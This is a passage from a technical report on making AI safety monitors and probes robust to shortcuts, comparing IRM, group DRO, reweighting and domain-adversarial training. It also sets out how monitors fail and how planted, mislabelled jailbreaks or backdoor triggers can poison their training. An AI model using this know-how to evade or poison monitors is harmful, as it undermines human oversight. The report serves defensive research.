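With nonlinear representations, more domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features near the training data. Everywhere else, it keeps all the features, and the classifier on top is the one ERM would learn. Almost no training examples fall in this second region, so the penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut features grows. But if a new domain is moderately far from all the training domains, nearly all of its examples fall in the second region. The model then makes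 the same predictions as ERM on the data where the developer wanted to improve on ERM. If the shortcuts are strong and their correlation with the label is reversed in the new domain, the model is wrong on almost every example.

The proof shows that a solution of this kind exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Still, a developer can't use the objective to rule it out. The same results hold for several variants of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between domains.

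### The gap between the penalty and invariance

IRMv1 can choose the wrong classifier even when there is only one shortcut. The original constraint requires the chance of harm to be the same across domains at every value of the representation. The IRMv1 penalty reduces this requirement to one number per domain, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel.

Kamath and colleagues found a case with the two features of Colored MNIST. In the monitor's terms, intent is right 90% of the time everywhere, while format is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. Labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is squared error, so the best output is the average label of inputs with the same features. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, IRMv1 converges to a classifier that outputs 0.96 when both features point to harm and 0.29 when only intent does. In the second domain, the correct outputs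 are 0.93 and 0.50. The first output is slightly too high and the second is much too low, but the two errors cancel exactly in the derivative. The errors also cancel in the first domain, so the penalty is zero.

In a test domain where format is right only 10% of the time, this classifier has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the classifier that uses intent alone. The method has made the monitor rely more on format than ordinary training would. Adding training domains does not help if format is right more than 72% of the time in all of them. On a matching version of Colored MNIST, neural networks trained with IRMv1 did no worse than those trained with ERM, but they no longer did better.

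A similar failure occurs with the logistic loss when intent is right 95% of the time and format is right 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. It does not occur when intent is right 80% of the time, as in the running example, where intent is the only useful rule with zero penalty in both domains. This is awkward for a developer because the failures appear when the stable feature is already the strongest one in the training data.

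Invariant risk minimization can also fail when data are limited. To imitate random sampling, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point in three training domains where the method otherwise works. No useful classifier then satisfied the constraint exactly, and the strict version returned the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 behaved well for moderate values of $\lambda$, but abruptly switched to the same zero predictor at larger values. For comparison, an error rate of 25% estimated from 1,000 examples has a standard error of 1.4 points, and reducing that to half a point takes about 7,500 examples per domain. A developer therefore has to find a $\lambda$ large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough to keep the signal.

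### The cost in training error

A penalty can also make the model worse at the task itself. The loss on an unseen domain equals the loss on the training domains plus the gap between the two. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that many methods shrink the gap but raise the training loss by more. Their main example is CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. On WILDS, a benchmark of shifts in real data, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, but ERM did better on unseen data on seven of the nine.

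As a remedy, they minimize the penalty only among models that already have the lowest possible training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{Penalty}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average training loss. In practice, each training step may deviate from the ordinary gradient by a limit that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, so early steps can reduce the penalty and late steps are almost pure ERM. Sener and Koltun report improvements when they add this to CORAL and to two other methods.

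The remedy can't help with a shortcut that improves the training loss, as Sener and Koltun acknowledge. In the example with intent and format, ERM's classifier has a loss of 0.252, while a classifier that uses intent alone has a loss of 0.500, so the constraint excludes the intent-only classifier the developer wants. The remedy suits cases where many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. A probe with thousands of weights may be such a case, but the penalty would then have to distinguish between models that all fit the training data perfectly, which the IRMv1 penalty barely does.

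### A test on frozen text representations

The published experiment closest to a probe is in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026). They ran texts through DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they left unchanged, averaged its output over the tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting 768 numbers. A simple linear probe has the same design. They trained the same classifier weights on the same data with ERM and with IRMv1, so only the objective differed.

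The researchers added shortcuts to three collections of text: book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one set-up, they inserted words that matched the label in 70% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and none in the test domain. In another, the shortcut and the label shared a hidden cause. In a third, the researchers selected examples so that the two correlated. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on the reversed test data in all nine combinations of collection and set-up, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate.

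They also tried a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other and 0% in the test domain.

| Task | Shortcut | ERM, reversed test data | IRMv1, reversed test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre (largest gain of the nine) | Inserted words | 14.7% | 72.8% |
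| Film genre (smallest gain of the nine) | Hidden common cause | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Profession, mean of ten pairs | Gender | 43.4% | 78.8% |

For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

The gains were smaller when the shortcut carried some meaning of its own. The team added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. At $\lambda = 100$, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A monitor could face the same trade-off with the word "bomb", which is a weak but relevant cue to harm.

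Two domains were enough in these experiments, although the space had 768 dimensions. This is consistent with the theory, because Rosenfeld and colleagues count the independent shortcuts whose strength varies, not the dimensions of the input, and each experiment varied essentially one. The researchers also knew the shortcut, varied it on purpose and kept the classes balanced. Earlier results on language tasks fit this explanation. Grunenwald and colleagues cite work on judging whether one sentence implies another. In that work, IRM helped little when the domains were natural genres of text and more when the researchers built the domains around a known bias. IRM also had no consistent advantage over ERM on WILDS.

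### Domains and classes in monitoring data

The linear theory describes a linear probe on frozen activations better than a network trained from scratch. If the activations encode both harm and the shortcuts roughly linearly, the probe can't form the two-region solution from the nonlinear proof, and the condition $E > d_e$ applies. Fomin's collection of malicious prompts, one of the larger ones, has 17 datasets after merging, which could expose at most 16 independent shortcuts. The number of shortcut dimensions may well be higher, because templates, length, language, vocabulary, politeness and the writing patterns of whichever model produced the text can each take up several.

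The original theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires far more domains. For inputs with $d$ dimensions and a representation that keeps $r$ of them, the number of domains must exceed $d - r + d/r$, which means at least 4,037 for 4,096-dimensional activations and $r = 100$. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

Datasets with a single class are a more basic obstacle. In an entirely malicious dataset, the share of harmful examples is 100% at every value of any representation, and in an entirely harmless one it is 0%. A representation that takes the same value in both datasets therefore violates the constraint. Only a representation that tells the datasets apart can satisfy it, so IRM here favours the features it should remove. The practical penalty has the same problem. A probe that recognizes the source and gives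 scores of +10 and −10 has a loss and a derivative close to zero in both datasets. A probe that uses intent has a much higher loss, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it the better choice.

Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one class. Pairing each malicious dataset with a harmless one would give every domain both classes, but a probe that recognizes the sources would still be right in every pair. The other six datasets contain both classes, but the constraint would allow a sufficiently flexible monitor to use the source for the eleven and the content for the six. Developers would need several sources that each contain both harmful and harmless examples, with a shortcut that is imperfect and varies in strength across sources.

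Probes also tend to separate the classes almost perfectly on familiar datasets, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. When a classifier separates the classes completely, the logistic loss and the IRMv1 penalty both fall towards zero as its scores grow, whichever features it uses. Arjovsky and colleagues and Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately added label noise, which prevents this in their experiments.

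A developer could settle for a weaker goal than stability everywhere. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat the training and test domains as random draws from one population of domains, and minimize the loss that a new domain would stay below with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their guarantee becomes precise only with many domains. The method could suit a company that adds similar products one after another, but new attacks are not random draws, because attackers choose ones that existing monitors miss.

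### Recent uses

*SIFT* (2026) appears to be the only direct use of IRM on a monitor. It checks whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. It combines IRM with domain-adversarial training, so a good result would not show that IRM helps.

IRM is harder to apply to guard models because developers usually build them by fine-tuning a language model to generate its verdict as text. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports that researchers designed IRM and related methods mainly for classifying images and tables, and had not adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. A guard model that answers with a single word is close enough to a classifier for IRM's penalty to apply, but fine-tuning changes the model's representation,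 which brings back the nonlinear failure.

Reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, have a similar problem with shortcuts such as length and style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses this problem by separating causal from non-causal factors in the representation. It has the same aim as IRM but uses a different method.

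*Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests applying the idea in prompting instead of training. A label gives a classifier only a few bits per example, which is too little to tell a stable mechanism from a shortcut. A language model can instead answer the same question under several personas, framings or languages and extract what the answers have in common. For a prompted monitor, this would mean judging the same transcript in several contexts. The model has to come up with these contexts itself, and they would still have to include the change that matters at deployment.

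IRM is easy to try on a linear probe because it only adds a term to the loss. It is harder to build domains in which a suspected shortcut varies and both classes appear. A developer who has built them could also label each example by whether the shortcut agrees with its class, and train directly on the examples where it does not.

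## When does optimizing for the worst group help a monitor?

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses labels of this kind. It minimizes the classifier's loss on whichever group of training examples has the highest loss. This can remove a shortcut from a monitor if the developers know the shortcut and have examples in which it predicts the wrong label. If they group the examples by data source instead, the monitor may well still rely on the shortcut.

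### The objective and the algorithm

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into $m$ groups and minimize the largest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. A group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the average under ERM, whereas its size makes no difference to the objective under group DRO. Only training uses the group labels, so the monitor does not need them after deployment.

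The same objective has a second form. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the maximum over groups equals the maximum over all mixtures of groups:

$$\max_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \;\; \sum_g q_g = 1$$

If a model's expected loss is at most $c$ in every group, it is also at most $c$ on any mixture of those groups.

The training algorithm adjusts the weights $q$ and the model in turn. It starts with equal weights. At each step, it picks a group $g$ at random, draws an example from that group and computes the loss $\ell$. It then makes two updates:

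$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell} \;\text{ (then rescale all weights to sum to 1)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$$

The first update raises the group's weight exponentially with its loss, and the second is an ordinary gradient step scaled by that weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which chose the group with the worst loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

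### Two ways to group the same data

In the example with intent and format, the most obvious groups are the two domains. With these groups, the worst-group error is 15% for format and 20% for intent, so group DRO selects format, as ERM does.

A classifier that outputs scores has the same problem. Domain B has the higher loss, so group DRO in effect trains on B alone. Format is still the stronger cue there, at 85% against 80%. The classifier follows format whenever the two cues conflict, and its accuracy at deployment is 10%.

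If the developers define groups by both class and format, they get four groups. Two contain the exceptions, which are harmful texts in a harmless-looking format and harmless texts in a harmful-looking format. Each of these two groups makes up 5% of the pooled data. A monitor that follows format gets every text in them wrong, while one that follows intent gets 80% right in each of the four groups.

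| Rule | Worst-group error, domains as groups | Worst-group error, class and format as groups | Error at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow format | 15% | 100% | 90% |
| Follow intent | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The algorithm quickly shifts weight to the exceptions. The classifier that ERM learns has an average loss of 0.095 on texts whose format agrees with the label and 1.665 on the exceptions, whose format doesn't. With a step size of 1, which is larger than a developer would normally use, one update for each group raises the weight of each exception group from 25% to 41%. Further training reduces the influence of format. The solution is the classifier that uses only intent, which has a loss of 0.500 in all four groups.

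The data, the model and the objective are the same in both cases, so the difference in results comes from the choice of groups. Mixtures of domains A and B only cover data in which format is right 85 to 95% of the time. Mixtures of the four groups cover every level of reliability from 0 to 100%, including the 10% found in deployment. Domains would have worked as groups only if format had been unreliable in one of them. For example, if there had been a third domain where format was right 60% of the time, following format would have given 40% error there, and group DRO would have selected intent.

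When each dataset has only one class, optimizing for the worst dataset fails for the same reason as IRM. A probe that recognizes which dataset a text came from has almost no loss on any of them. Making a separate group for each combination of dataset and class does not help, because the groups that would expose this shortcut are empty. The developers first have to find or write harmful texts that look like the harmless datasets, and harmless texts that look like the harmful ones.

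### Why large models need regularization

A large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions. The average training loss and the worst group's training loss are then both close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land, so a network can memorize those and rely on the background for the rest. The team also trained models to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond hair correlates with being female. A third task was to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, which correlates with words such as "never". They trained one set of models for 20 to 300 passes through the data and stopped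 another after one pass for images and three for text.

| Task | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The figures are worst-group accuracy on test data. A network whose training is stopped early can't memorize the exceptions, so it has to make errors in some group. ERM leaves the errors in the smallest groups, which is why early stopping lowered its worst-group accuracy on the images. Group DRO spreads them more evenly. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image tasks but did not help on the sentence pairs. Small groups are easier to overfit, and adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss to account for this raised worst-group accuracy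 on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A linear probe is much smaller than these networks, but it may still have thousands of weights and be trained on few examples of the exceptions. If it separates its training data perfectly, group DRO is as ineffective as it is for a large network, so the developer needs early stopping or a weight penalty here too.

One advantage of linear probes is that simple reweighting may come close to the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses such as a linear probe's logistic loss, this solution also minimizes an ordinary weighted average of the group losses for some fixed set of weights, though the developer does not know these weights in advance.

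### Toxic comments

The closest early example of a safety monitor is a toxicity classifier. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained one on CivilComments, a dataset of about 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowdworkers had labelled each comment as toxic or not and recorded whether it mentioned any of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. A classifier can learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, so they measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, which makes 16 overlapping groups.

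| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal weight for the two classes | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, two classes | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal weight for four groups (class and mention of Black identity) | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO, the same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 14 points, but giving the two classes equal weight accounts for 13 of them, and the remaining point is within the variation between runs. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and ERM's main error was missing them. For example, it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention smaller religions. Equal class weights make a classifier more likely to flag any comment, much as a lower threshold does, so most of the gain probably did not come from removing a shortcut.

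The shortcut was still visible after training with group DRO on the two classes. The classifier wrongly flagged 27.8% of non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, compared with 7.4% of those that mention Christians. Adding Black identity to the groups slightly improved accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention it, but reduced accuracy on others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Using all 512 combinations of class and identities did no better.

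Worst-group accuracy also counts a missed toxic comment and a false alarm equally, which few monitor operators would do. Operators could instead set one threshold for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary traffic, then report recall for each harmful group and the false positive rate for each harmless one. Sending uncertain cases to a second reviewer may not make accuracy more equal across groups. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure could widen the accuracy gap.

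The test comments came from new articles but mentioned the same identities as the training comments, which is the situation group DRO is designed for. On the other nine WILDS datasets, which all involve unseen domains, group DRO scored below ERM.

### Simpler methods

Balancing the groups means discarding examples from the large groups or repeating those from the small ones, so that each group has equal influence. In the example with intent and format, this gives exactly the same classifier as group DRO, because format no longer predicts the label once all four groups have equal weight. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing classes or groups matched the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks, while being faster and adding no hyperparameters.

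Balancing can fail when some groups are harder to fit than others. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, balancing came within six points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the two image tasks. On the sentence pairs, it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%, because the network had fitted the small groups too closely at the expense of the rest.

Idrissi and colleagues also report that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. In the running example, the monitor that follows format has higher average accuracy than the one that follows intent (90% against 80%) but lower worst-group accuracy (zero against 80%), so a developer's choice between them depends on which measure they use. Comparing worst-group accuracy takes little labelled data, because 64 validation examples per group are enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 5 points.

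Retraining only the last layer requires group labels for just a small part of the data. The developer trains a network with ERM, collects a set with the same number of examples from each group, and refits the final linear layer on it. The method comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It assumes that the earlier layers already represent the stable feature but the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) reports that retraining the classifier on a separate part of the data compares well with group DRO, which can overfit small groups.

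This method suits probes unusually well because a linear probe is already a final layer on a frozen network, so training it on group-balanced data amounts to last-layer retraining. The assumption is also plausible in at least some cases, since Yoo and Skapars found that the activations contained the signal their deception probe had missed.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not need group labels for the training data. It first trains a model with ERM for a limited time and records the training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated $\lambda$ times. The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails.

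In the running example, the first model always follows format, so its mistakes are the 10% of texts in which format is wrong. Including each of these texts nine times ($\lambda = 9$) balances the four groups. Any $\lambda$ between 2.25 and 36 makes the second model follow intent, while a larger value makes it predict the opposite of what format indicates. The developer still needs a validation set with group labels to choose $\lambda$, because selecting by average accuracy on data like the training set would give $\lambda = 1$, which is ERM.

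Across four tasks, including CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The method trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong, so the first model must make mistakes. If the first model is a probe that classifies its training data almost perfectly, there are almost no examples to repeat, and the developer has to stop its training early.

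### Results with very few exceptions

These methods have mostly had hundreds of exceptions to learn from. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and last-layer retraining with far fewer. Eight of their nine image datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In those eight, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

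Worst-group accuracy averaged 22% across the nine datasets before any correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after group DRO. The results varied widely. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% on a task with coloured squares, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on one version of a smile-detection task.

The comparison put last-layer retraining at an avoidable disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images for the balanced set. The networks already classified most of those images correctly, so retraining had little left to learn from them. On the ninth dataset, which had 93 training images in its smallest group, last-layer retraining did best of all the methods, raising worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

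Model selection was unreliable with two validation images per group, because accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Finding the groups automatically was also difficult. The researchers clustered the images by which features the network had used and inspected the clusters by hand, but they could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets.

A method that needs no group labels had the highest average, at 63%. It edits images until the classifier changes its answer, gets the correct labels from a teacher, and adds the edited images the classifier got wrong to the training data. The teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, which a developer would not normally have. A human expert could replace it but would cost more.

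### Mislabelled and planted data

An example can be hard because it is an exception to a shortcut or because its label is wrong. Just Train Twice repeats both kinds. Suppose 10% of the labels in the running example are random errors. The first model still follows format, and it now disagrees with the label on 18% of the texts. Format is misleading in half of these, and the label is wrong in the other half. A more reliable shortcut makes this worse. If format is right 99% of the time, label errors of only 1% are enough to make up half of the repeated texts.

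Monitoring data can easily have this much noise, as the relabelling of Hopkins and colleagues' lie dataset and of the PolicyGuard data showed.

Group DRO has a related weakness. If a quarter of the labels in one dataset are random errors, no classifier can have an expected logistic loss below 0.56 on that dataset. Group DRO may then put most weight on that dataset even though no further improvement is possible there, and too little on datasets where the classifier could still improve.

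An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting examples. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025) added deliberately mislabelled or altered images to the training data, usually 1% of the total. In one type of attack, the planted images had a trigger pattern and a wrong label, so that the trained classifier would misclassify any image with the trigger. Just Train Twice selected 98 to 100% of the planted images for repetition, along with 95 to 97% of the images in the smallest genuine group. In one case, this repetition raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

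Defences that remove suspicious examples before training tend to look for the same signs of difficulty. One such defence reduced accuracy on the smallest group from 55% to 41% because it also deleted genuine exceptions. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, loss alone can't separate planted examples from genuine minority ones. Their experiments used images and an attacker who knew which groups were easiest to learn, so the risk for text monitors may be smaller.

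Data poisoning is still a realistic risk for a monitor trained on public jailbreak collections or user reports. An attacker could submit jailbreaks that contain a rare phrase and label them harmless. These would fall into the group of texts that are labelled harmless but look harmful, one of the groups whose weight these methods raise. If that group has 500 of 10,000 examples and 50 of them are planted, balancing four groups raises the planted examples' share of the total weight from 0.5% to 2.5%. Labelling the groups by hand therefore does not remove the danger. But small groups are quick to check, so the developers can review every example in them before raising their weight.

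Weighting by difficulty is safer where a program can check the answers. For example, in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often a language model solves them. There are few judgements of harm that a program can check.

### Groups that a developer can label in advance

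The developers of a monitor already know several properties that could act as shortcuts. Language and product surface are usually in the metadata. Another language model can label the topic and format of each text, so group labels are much easier to get than they were when Liu and colleagues tried to do without them. The developers can also collect benign lookalikes, such as questions about how malware works, crime fiction, and requests to "kill" a process. They have to cross each property with the class, so that harmful requests in Indonesian form one group and harmless requests in Indonesian form another.

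Grouping examples by every combination of properties soon produces too many groups. Ten languages, four product surfaces, six topics and two classes make 480 groups, many of which would contain few or no harmful examples. It is more practical to group by a few properties that developers have reason to suspect, for instance because a simple word-counting classifier can predict the label from them.

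The groups do not have to match the shortcut perfectly. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% after training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

Balancing groups also changes the class mix that the monitor learns from, so the developers have to set its threshold again on ordinary traffic.

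Even with well-chosen groups, the guarantee covers only changes in their proportions. A monitor trained on groups for English and Indonesian has some protection if Indonesian traffic grows from 1% to 50%, but none if users start writing in Swahili. Similarly, training on groups for attacks in emails and web pages doesn't guarantee protection against an attack hidden in an image caption, because that attack isn't a mixture of the two.

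The contents of a group can also change, but group DRO treats each group as a fixed distribution, as Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) note in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. For example, if harmful texts in a plain email format form one group, next year's phishing emails may belong to that group and still differ from last year's. An extension of group DRO therefore also trains against small changes to each example's internal representation, up to a chosen distance for each group. Shen and colleagues learn these distances from validation data instead of trying many values by hand. This training can protect against variants close to the training examples, but a new type of attack may differ from those examples much more. Developers also still need validation examples with group labels.

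## Does hiding the domain from a monitor make it generalize?

Hiding the domain can help if every training domain has the same mix of harmful and harmless examples and the domains differ only in ways unrelated to harm. Otherwise, it can discard information about harm or preserve the shortcut the developers wanted to remove. The standard method, domain-adversarial training, changes the features, while group DRO reweights the examples.

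### Three networks and a reversed gradient

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three networks together. A feature extractor $G_f$ turns an input into a vector of features. A label classifier $G_y$ uses the features to predict the label, which for a monitor is harmful or harmless. A domain classifier $G_d$ uses the same features to predict the domain $e_i$ of the input. The objective is

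$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(G_y(G_f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\ell\big(G_d(G_f(x_i)),\,e_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the three networks and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the domain loss. Because of the minus sign, the domain classifier maximizes the objective by predicting the domain as well as it can. The feature extractor minimizes it by making the label easy to predict and the domain hard to predict.

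A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier lets ordinary training software do both at once. When an example passes forward through the networks, the layer leaves its features unchanged. When the gradient of the domain loss passes back, the layer flips its sign. With a learning rate $\mu$, the update to the feature extractor is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial \theta_f}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

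where $\ell_y$ and $\ell_d$ are the label loss and the domain loss. The domain classifier itself receives the normal gradient, so it keeps improving as the features change. Ideally, training ends when it can only guess. The developers then discard it and keep the other two networks.

Ganin and colleagues designed the method for domain adaptation. Their label classifier learns from labelled source examples, while the domain classifier learns to distinguish source examples from unlabelled target examples. In one demonstration, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, but the domain-adversarial network classified all of them correctly. For domain generalization, the domain classifier instead learns to distinguish the training domains from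 one another.

A linear probe has no feature extractor of its own to train, and training the monitored model would change the system that the probe is meant to monitor. Developers can instead add a small trainable layer between the activations and the probe, or remove domain information directly from the activations.

### The error bound

The method comes from a result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, the error $R_T$ in the target domain satisfies

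$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)+\beta$$

with a further term for estimating the distance from finite samples. The first term, $R_S(h)$, is the error in the source domain, which ordinary training reduces.

The second term measures how far apart the inputs of the two domains are. If two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on 10% of the source inputs and 60% of the target inputs, their disagreement rates differ by 0.5. The distance $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical, so researchers train a domain classifier and use its error rate $\epsilon$ to estimate a closely related distance as $2(1-2\epsilon)$. This estimate is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The domain classifier should be at least as flexible as the label classifier,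 or the label classifier could use domain differences that the domain classifier cannot detect.

The third term, $\beta$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can have on the two domains. If the domains have conflicting definitions of harm, $\beta$ is large and no classifier can do well on both. Calculating $\beta$ requires target labels, so domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms on the assumption that the third stays small.

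Without alignment, the bound is of little use for monitoring data. A domain classifier with a 5% error rate gives an estimated distance of 1.8. The bound includes half that distance, which alone allows an error of 90%. Monitoring datasets are about this easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a linear classifier on a model's raw activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

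For a domain that supplied no data, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, proved a similar bound. It starts from the mixture of training domains that is closest to the unseen domain and adds up four quantities:

- the average training error, weighted by each domain's share of that mixture
- the largest distance between any two training domains
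- the distance $\gamma$ from the mixture to the unseen domain
- the difference between the correct labels in the mixture and in the unseen domain

Domain-adversarial training reduces only the first two. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) says that researchers hope for a smaller $\gamma$ when they align the training domains. But features on which English and Indonesian prompts look the same, for example, may still separate both from Swahili prompts.

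### A shortcut that is equally common in both domains

In the example with intent and format, half of the texts in each domain are harmful. Format agrees with the label 95% of the time in domain A and 85% in domain B, but within each domain it is wrong equally often for harmful and harmless texts, so exactly half of the texts in each domain have a harmful-looking format. If a representation keeps only format, the domain classifier therefore can't use it to tell the domains apart.

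The same is true of intent alone. The two features together do reveal a little about the domain, because they agree in 77% of the texts in A and 71% in B. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the network hides this difference by dropping intent, because format has the lower training loss. The resulting monitor is right 10% of the time at deployment, like the one trained with ERM, and its AUROC there falls from 0.15 to 0.10 because intent no longer contributes to the score.

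Unlabelled data from deployment would not help. Half of the texts there have a harmful-looking format, as in training, so training and deployment data are also indistinguishable by format alone. In the bound, the training error is 10% and the distance is zero, but $\beta$ is 1, because the training and deployment errors of any rule that uses only format add up to 100%. With intent alone, $\beta$ is 0.4.

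*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that alignment can create this problem where none existed. In its example, each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns the domains perfectly, since both then fill the interval from 0 to 1, but it also places the positive half of each domain on the negative half of the other. Any classifier on the aligned data is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1.

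### Unequal class frequencies

If the features are identically distributed in two domains, a monitor that uses them must flag the same share of texts in both. This is a problem when harm is more common in one of them. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of harmful texts and $r$ the share that the monitor flags. Its error in domain A is at least $|r-\pi_A|$, because flagging too many or too few texts guarantees mistakes, and the same holds for B. Adding the two gives the bound that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for classifiers that must treat two groups of people alike:

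$$R_A+R_B\;\ge\;|\pi_A-\pi_B|$$

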